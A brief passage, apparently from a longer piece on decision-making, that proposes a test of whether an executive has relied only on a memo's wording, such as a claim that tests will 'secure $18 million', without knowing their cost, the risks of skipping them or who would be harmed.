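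Such a test could also show whether a decision-maker has relied on a memo's wording. An executive who has read only that the tests will "secure $18 million" should be able to say what they will cost, what could go wrong without them and who would be harmed.
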